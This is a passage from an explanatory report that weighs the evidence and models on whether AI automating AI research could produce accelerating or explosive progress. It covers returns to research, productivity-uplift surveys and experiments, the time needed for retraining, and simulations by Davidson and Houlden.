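Later models also differ from the 2023 model in scope. Davidson's work with Eth starts from full automation and leaves out the growth in spending and hardware that accounted for much of the 2023 result. Cunningham and colleagues add data as a separate input.

Davidson's 2023 model and Tadepalli's model also treat the last human tasks differently. In Davidson's, a finite amount of effective compute is enough to automate everything, so human bottlenecks can delay full automation but cannot prevent it as long as effective compute keeps growing. In Tadepalli's, some work always remains for people, and whether it holds back progress depends on how quickly it shrinks.

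## Is the loop already strong enough to sustain itself?

AI already does part of AI research, so a version of the loop is running. Whether it could keep accelerating without more people or chips depends on how much research effort each improvement in AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much would be enough and compared that with the best figure they could find for what AI adds now.

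### What each point of capability has to add

Their condition follows from the rule that the elasticities around all the loops must add up to more than 1. The short loop contributes 1 − β. In the longer loop, a one per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by m per cent, each per cent of capability raises research effort by u per cent, and each per cent of effort speeds up discovery by λ per cent. Progress accelerates if

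(1 − β) + λum > 1, or equivalently r × u × m > 1

If AI did all the research and A measured how efficiently that AI runs, a one per cent rise in A would raise research effort by one per cent. The product um would then be 1, and the condition would reduce to the familiar r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs each grew roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles (calculated here from their regression). They assume that doubling efficiency raises the score by the same amount. They define capability as the exponential of the score, so m is 6.5 and u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point.

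The product exceeds 1 only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

No study measures u directly. Cunningham and colleagues approximate it from uplift, the productivity gains that AI users report. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, according to the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the technical report that accompanies the model). A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of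 15%. At that rate, doubling A raises research effort by only about half, whereas at r = 1 research effort would have to double (own arithmetic).

### How fragile is the result?

The 15% requirement is based on efficiency growing threefold a year, but newer estimates of that growth are higher. The table shows the requirement at the published growth rates, with research effort still tripling each year and m still at 6.5 (own arithmetic).

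| Yearly growth in A | r | Needed per index point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15.4% | 11.7-fold |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13.5% | 8.7-fold |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% | 4.5-fold |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% | 3.2-fold |

A fourfold uplift meets the requirement only above about seven times a year, which is within the range of current estimates. It falls just short at six times a year and exceeds the requirement at ten.

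But raising the growth rate of A alone probably makes the loop look too strong. If research effort quadruples each year instead of tripling, the requirement at tenfold growth rises back to 9.3%, just above what the fourfold uplift provides. The tenfold rate is also hard to reconcile with the index. With m at 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year by itself. Claude's score rose by 16 points in somewhat more than a year, and training compute probably grew in that time too. Either efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold, or each gain in efficiency added fewer points than an equal gain in compute. In the second case, m is below 6.5 and the requirement rises again (own arithmetic).

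The 9% figure is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. They add that uplift on people's own tasks is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, in line with its estimated share of the cost of training models, making it four times as productive raises research effort by 59%, or about 2.9% a point (own arithmetic), which is far below every requirement in the table.

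An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17%, enough to meet even the strictest requirement (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Their judgement that it is probably not yet self-sustaining is more reliable than the exact figures, because several favourable assumptions would have to hold at once to overturn it.

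### What AI users report, and what experiments find

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about the speed of their work and its value. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed one. Value is closer than speed to what "research effort" means in the models.

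The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Spread over 16 index points, a twofold gain is about 4% per point and a threefold gain about 7%, so even the reported speedup is slightly below the lowest requirement in the table (own arithmetic).

One of the questions about value also covered other years. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents believed their uplift had grown by about half in the past year but expected it to grow by only a quarter in the next.

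Even these answers may be too high. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

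Anthropic's figures have similar weaknesses. METR notes that the Mythos Preview system card relied on a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that people answering such polls compare how long their current tasks would take with and without AI, including tasks they wouldn't have done without it.

Experiments avoid the problem of self-assessment but have found much smaller effects. In late 2025, METR (2026) again compared developers' work on open-source software with and without AI. For developers who had taken part in the first experiment, AI reduced the time a task took by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For new recruits, it reduced the time by 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks AI probably did speed up these developers, and that the true gain could be much larger for the people and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment. As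 AI becomes more useful, such experiments get harder to run, because developers lose more by doing tasks without it.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) takes a third approach, examining how seven METR technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. Estimated time savings on tasks where they used it ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, since people who finish some tasks ten times as fast probably do not produce ten times as much value.

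### How far can agents get alone?

Surveys of people who use AI provide little evidence about what AI can discover without them. To measure this, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR applied this measure to six models in NanoGPT, the training contest described in the previous section. Each agent started from the March 2026 record, had access to 32 chips, and could spend up to about $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. METR then reran the agents' solutions to separate real gains from random variation in training time.

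GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, although their original results seemed to show some. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. By comparison, METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest by April 2026.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected other changes, such as stopping the training of one part of the network once the model came very close to the target, because they fitted this one contest too closely.

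The horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate that human work costs $2,500 for each 1% gain. If the cost is $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The size of the agents' contribution is more certain than its dollar value. METR's setup was probably wasteful, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced much larger gains.

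The human results are more favourable to a strong loop. As contributors cut training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% gain took about the same amount of work. In Jones's law, that means β was close to zero over this range, so r would be very high. METR doubts that the work needed for each gain would stay so stable over a wider range, and its estimates leave out work by outside researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed. But if the pattern is real, there were still improvements left when the agents slowed down, and the agents could not find them.

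If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, there would be no budget above which people were the better buy, and so no expenditure horizon. METR notes that many definitions would count AI research as automated if this happened across all frontier work. On NanoGPT, the models it tested were far from that point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which may waste less effort on dead ends. The test also left out people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

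### The companies' own measures

AI companies can observe much more of their own research than outsiders can, but they choose which figures to publish and have a commercial interest in how those figures look. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers merge each day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers more than a twofold uplift.

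*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader measure from Anthropic. The share of research and development work that the company's AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But this share doesn't measure progress, because companies give AI the tasks it does well and people keep the ones that delay the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

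According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This could be consistent with the fourfold uplift that staff reported in April. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in its productivity makes research about 1.6 times as fast, as calculated above. Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace therefore also suggests that the loop is well below the threshold.

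The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Spending on agents gives another way to estimate u. Cunningham and colleagues show that u equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of one index point relative to having more AI researchers. Older estimates imply that one index point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. To reach the 15% requirement, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the top of that range is right, and slightly more than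 its entire budget if the bottom is right (own arithmetic).

METR assumed a junior AI researcher earns $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's median spending on agents was about half that, and experiments probably cost more than either the agents or the researcher. Agents are therefore unlikely to account for half of research spending yet. But median spending on them quadrupled between June and late August, so this could change soon.

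Evidence on AI skill is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than researchers did 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

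A newer example comes from a video Anthropic made for investors before its stock market listing, which Willison described in November 2026. Co-founder Tom Brown said that Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Moving to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. If the comparison is fair, the gain on this task was enormous, and it also widened the supply of chips Anthropic can use. But engineers can check such work quickly by running the model, so AI might help much less with research whose results take longer to judge. In the same sales pitch, Brown forecast that Claude would eventually find efficiency gains by itself, at an ever faster rate.

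Anthropic does not claim to have closed the loop. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures the company set out in June 2026: the trend stalls, AI makes research more efficient while people keep directing it, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic placed itself in the second. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their judgement relies on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, so it does not independently support that calibration.

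### What do AI researchers expect?

Many researchers take the loop seriously but disagree about how strong it will be. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole process. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

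All but two of the 25 interviewees were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as though it followed from automating AI research. This is the step in Good's argument that the models give reason to doubt. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what automation the interviewees expect than about whether it would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

The sample also leans towards people interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, finding some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through their own contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. The interviews took place before coding agents spread rapidly in 2026. Seventeen participants thought companies would increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use. If they are right, tests of released models will understate how much AI already contributes.

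Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, expects AI to keep improving itself without causing a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that a runaway loop has to be closed, produce larger gains each time round, and run without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent this, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. What linear progress implies, however, depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal gains in points correspond to equal multiples of compute. A straight line there already means exponential growth in the underlying technology, so it would rule out acceleration but not rapid progress.

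Lambert's first source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked. METR's later test on NanoGPT partly supports his argument. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings, but it also found the improvement in data loading that the maintainer admired.

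He also expects company politics to slow the loop, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. He considers this a minor obstacle to progress, but one that makes AI less likely to run the whole process unsupervised.

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that running more agents at once brings diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. AI could eventually remove this limit by assigning the tasks itself. But returns would still diminish because, Lambert argues, copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. In Jones's law, this would make λ lower for AI researchers than for human ones, whose training and interests differ more. Estimates of r from human research would then be too high for automated research, and a loop that seemed to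 be above the threshold could still fade.

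## How much does the time for one round of improvement matter?

Under the equation L = CA, each improvement in AI enlarges the research workforce immediately. In practice, a better training method helps only after somebody has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date or only become very fast.

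### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Suppose that A rises at a rate that depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A), and that f is always positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Ord adds up these times, from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A reaches a singularity at time t*. If it is infinite, A keeps growing but stays finite at every date. When f is a power of A, as in Jones's law with full automation, the integral is finite whenever growth accelerates.

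Other equations allow acceleration without a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate of A is log A. This rate rises without limit, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. To solve the equation, let u = log A. The growth rate of A is then the rate of change of u:

du/dt = u, so u = u₀e^t and A = A₀^(e^t)

The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the number of times A has doubled since A = 1 itself doubles at regular intervals, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. A soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

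Ord thinks this equation could describe AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also preferred it, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But few equations lie between exponential growth and a singularity, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

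An equation without a singularity can grow faster over the range that matters than one with a singularity. Starting from A = 3, dA/dt = A log A has no singularity but reaches three quadrillion, about fifty doublings, after 3.5 units of time. dA/dt = A^1.1 takes 8.7 units to get there and becomes infinite at 9.0 (own arithmetic). Nobody expects either equation to hold for fifty doublings, so the singularity may make no practical difference.

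Researchers also cannot detect a coming singularity by measuring current returns, because the integral depends on levels of A that AI has not yet reached. Ord gives the example of a capability measure whose monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then 30%. Such acceleration would imply a singularity under a power law, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. He therefore treats measured returns above the threshold as only limited evidence that an explosion is under way.

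The choice of scale matters less for singularities than for acceleration. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does log A. But A can grow faster than exponentially without log A doing so. The exceptions are measures that can become infinite when a limited task is complete. For example, an AI system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

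### Rounds that take time

If each round of improvement takes time, A rises in steps. In Ord's step-by-step version of the equation, each round adds f(A) to A, so A is finite after any finite number of rounds, no matter how quickly f grows.

Suppose that every round takes six months and adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. A grows much faster than exponentially, but it is still finite after a century. In the continuous version, where A grows at a rate of A² per six months, A becomes infinite after six months, when the stepwise version has reached 2 (own arithmetic).

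A singularity becomes possible if the rounds get shorter. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the total time for infinitely many rounds is

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months

The table compares this sequence with rounds of constant length and with rounds that cannot take less than a month (own arithmetic).

| Time since the start | Rounds completed if each takes six months | If each takes 0.8 times as long as the last | The same, but never less than one month |
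|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 months | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 29 months | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 30 months | 5 | no limit | 13 |
| 36 months | 6 | – | 19 |

Without a minimum time per round, the twentieth round takes less than three days and the fortieth about 44 minutes. A one-month minimum prevents the singularity, but if each round doubles A, A still rises about 8,000-fold in the first 30 months and about 4,000-fold a year after that. If every round took six months, A would rise 32-fold in the first 30 months.

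Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity. Making each round shorter than the last does not guarantee a finite total. If the nth round takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are.

He illustrates this with two extreme loops. In one, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. Yet if both start at A = 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds of the first loop, while the second adds only about 14 to A in its first million rounds (this report's arithmetic). The theorem is correct but a poor guide to which loop would be more dangerous.

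We cannot infer the generation time from doubling times either. A loop that doubles A in each one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A in each two-second round. If the gain per round keeps growing, doubling times can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length.

### What keeps a round from getting shorter?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for one round of improvement can approach zero. The time varies greatly with what is being improved. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, developing a better pre-training method takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same will probably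 soon run out of useful changes.

Progress may therefore pass through several phases. At first, A grows exponentially at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided that each round still improves A by the same percentage. Growth then slows as A approaches a ceiling.

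This is a plausible sequence rather than a forecast, because Ord does not estimate the minimum generation time. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. He also does not think a minimum generation time would make progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

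### The time it takes to retrain

Pre-training is the most obvious long step, since it can occupy large data centres for months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to avoid it. AI researchers could focus on scaffolds, prompts and short additional training, or learn to modify parts of an existing model. They might also find an approach to AI that requires no long training runs.

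Companies could also use better algorithms to shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. The length of a run is partly an economic choice, and companies would have more reason to finish early if models soon became outdated.

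Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. They suggest that training time could approach zero if each run is somewhat faster than the last. Ord's theorem shows that a singularity also requires the runs to shorten quickly enough. But an explosion in Eth and Davidson's sense only requires progress to keep accelerating, and a long series of ever-shorter runs could produce a great deal of progress before their length reaches a minimum.

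Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. In Jones's law, this number is 1/(λ − β), so five doublings correspond to λ − β = 0.2 (own arithmetic). With retraining, the company also has to halve its training time to double the pace, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

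The same reasoning implies that retraining never turns acceleration into fading, because it adds only one to the number of software doublings needed for the pace of progress to double. The effect is still large in the most extreme scenarios, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software and retraining means that it takes two. The argument assumes that the same chips can always complete a smaller training run in proportionately less time. This may not hold for very short runs, because training consists of many updates that each start from the result of the last. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could then slow progress much more.

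He also built a simple simulation of the period after full automation. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes into finding better algorithms and half into continually retraining the AI. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes into research and every discovery takes effect at once. The table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in each version.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
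|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, a much larger effect than the 20% in the simpler calculation. The results differ because the simulation starts with training runs of a fixed length even though software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while the simpler calculation assumes that companies shortened their runs along the way. Retraining would therefore matter most if full automation arrived suddenly. Davidson thinks the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already fallen to about a month, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

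The simulation may still understate the delay. It adds the results of retraining continuously, so every hour of training improves the AI immediately. But a model trained from scratch contributes nothing until it is good enough to replace the old one. If that takes some minimum time, the infinite values in the table disappear, although growth may still be very fast.

### Research that has to happen in order

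Even without training runs, some research takes time because one step depends on another. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with the production of ordinary goods. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because two teams may produce the same blueprint, and the second copy is almost worthless when everyone can already use the first.

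Additional researchers therefore help only as far as they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell thinks models of technological development lack a parameter for this ability, and argues that its limits could delay a singularity even after AI has automated all research.

Jones's λ allows for duplicated work, but his law sets no limit on how fast research can go as researchers are added. Suppose instead that a project takes one researcher 100 days, and that ten of those days are spent on steps that must be done one after another. The project will then take at least ten days however many researchers join, so adding researchers can make it at most ten times as fast (own arithmetic).

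So it matters whether better software produces more AI researchers or faster ones. More copies cannot shorten the ten days, but AI that thinks ten times as fast could reduce them to one, unless the steps involve waiting for an experiment. In L = CA, the two kinds of improvement are equivalent. The limit on dividing work would matter less if AI companies used efficiency gains mainly for speed, as long as experiments became faster too.

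### A reproduction number for AI

Ord's theorem concerns infinity, which leaves open how much a delay slows growth before then. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, addresses this with a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement:

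R = χa/h

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from better AI, and h (σ in Burtsev's notation) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The factor χ is the share of the potential gain that remains after testing, review, training and deployment. The effect of a small improvement grows from one round to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if R is below 1.

When AI does all the research under Jones's law and none of the gain is lost, a equals λ and h equals β, so R equals r (own derivation). Unlike r, R also depends on χ, the share of the potential gain that is put to use. With a = 1.5 and h = 1, a company that uses half of the potential gain has an R of 0.75. If it improves its testing and review enough to use 80%, R rises to 1.2, even though its AI is no more capable. People can remain involved throughout, as long as they don't hold up too much of the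 work.

The delay, τ, limits how quickly an R above 1 can have an effect, but it does not change whether R is above 1. However much research a company does, a small lead over its expected path can grow by at most a factor of R during each delay. With R = 1.5, the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if the delay is six months, and at most about 130-fold if it is one month (own arithmetic). When R is only slightly above 1, growth is so gradual at first that it may look like ordinary progress.

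Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that use a six-month delay. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level he calls artificial general intelligence and another 72 to reach superintelligence. In a scenario where R stays below 1 throughout, the second interval falls to 53 years. With the strongest feedback he considers, it falls to less than half a year. He chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, and no data support them.

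In the fastest scenario, the step from general intelligence to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, less than the delay. The systems that speed up research during that step therefore have not yet reached general intelligence (my inference from his figures). This limits the protection a delay offers, because improvements already under development can produce a large jump before the newest AI has contributed anything.

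### Several laboratories in one loop

An improvement at one AI company can also speed up research at others, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Burtsev represents this with a matrix of reproduction numbers, whose entries measure each company's effect on itself and on every other company. Small improvements grow across the network if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

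Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 units from every unit of improvement at the other. If both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, which puts them above the threshold of 1 that neither reaches alone (own arithmetic). A laboratory that measured only its internal loop would miss the other's contribution.

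Burtsev proves the result only for a network without delays, but sharing discoveries between companies takes time. In his scenarios, an open network of laboratories takes 2.8 years to move from general intelligence to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that share little. The open network does less research and has a longer delay, but its members gain more from one another. These inputs are also invented. The advantage would be smaller if the laboratories often made the same discoveries independently, because they would gain less from sharing.

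## How fast and how far would fully automated research go?

If r is above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates at first. Its total progress also depends on how fast research is going once AI has taken over and how much room for improvement is left. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate all three and simulate the resulting progress. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

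### The scenario

If an AI company with 1,000 researchers replaced each of them with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, it would have 30,000 AI researchers doing the work of 900,000 people. This may be a modest assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

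From then on, the company's compute stays fixed, which is a conservative assumption because new chips would probably keep arriving and speed up progress further. Another assumption is that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or get legal advice. The probabilities therefore apply only if full automation happens and people then let it continue uninterrupted.

### Four lines of code

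The model is Jones's law with labour and experiments combined at σ = 1, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's cases. Compute is fixed, so only labour, whose share of research effort is 1 − γ, can grow. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply λ by this share and call the result p. Their r is p/β, so it already accounts for the fixed stock of chips.

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Double A.
2. Add the time this doubling took to the clock.
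3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which is below 1 when r is above 1.
4. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when A reaches its limit.

The first doubling takes three months divided by the initial speed-up. This is half the six months that Forethought assumed for a doubling of efficiency, because Davidson and Houlden measure A in numbers of AI researchers. They judge that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of the number of researchers, since it also allows a company to train a more capable model.

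They run the simulation many times, drawing each parameter at random from a range. The initial speed-up is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, and r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away. They set p to about 0.3 but know of no good evidence for that value.

### What counts as a year of progress

A year of progress is the amount AI improved in a typical recent year, from better software and more compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half. With compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software improvement, or 24 doublings of A.

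It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and three more to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year, so three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase. For the effect of a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In his guess, the 30,000 AI researchers would become 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and far more capable than any human expert.

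A year of progress here means a year at the pace up to about 2025. If software has improved faster since then, as the newer estimates of A suggest, three of these years would amount to less than three years of progress at today's pace.

### The initial speed-up

Most of the evidence for the initial speed-up consists of AI researchers' guesses. Their answers about how much faster software would improve with abundant AI labour implied a factor of 10. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, the total came to 28. Their answers about how much less they would achieve with less compute implied 21. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gives 5 for a system less capable than the one in the model and 417 for a more capable one.

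Davidson and Houlden also calculate the speed-up from Jones's law, setting λ to 0.6 and labour's share to 0.5. Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast involves no duplication, so it speeds up progress by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, supports the same conclusion. It imagines an AI company with fewer researchers and less time but the same total compute. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a vast number of automated researchers to make much more. But if experiments are hard to replace with labour, losing researchers can slow progress far more than adding them speeds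 it up. At σ = 0.5, with labour and experiments equally weighted, losing nine tenths of the labour cuts research effort by a factor of 5.5, while ten times the labour raises it by a factor of only 1.8 (own arithmetic).

The median of 8 is lower than nearly all these estimates. Davidson and Houlden reduced it because less capable AI will already have sped up research and made the easy discoveries before full automation. The reason is sensible, but the size of the reduction is a judgement. An error in it directly affects the results, because doubling the initial speed-up makes everything in the simulation happen twice as fast.

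### The returns to research

The estimate of r begins with Erdil and colleagues' figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines to design algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
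| Returns decline before full automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data, but the reduction from 4 to 3 is a guess. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 comes from an OpenAI study that measured progress at a fixed level of capability and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch's estimate of nine months.

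The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the median changes little. Davidson and Houlden then allow r to be up to three times higher or lower. About 58% of this range is above 1 (own arithmetic), so acceleration is only slightly more likely than not in the model. As a check, they estimated r from efficiency alone, without converting capabilities into extra researchers, and got a value between 1 and 2.

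### How far away are the limits?

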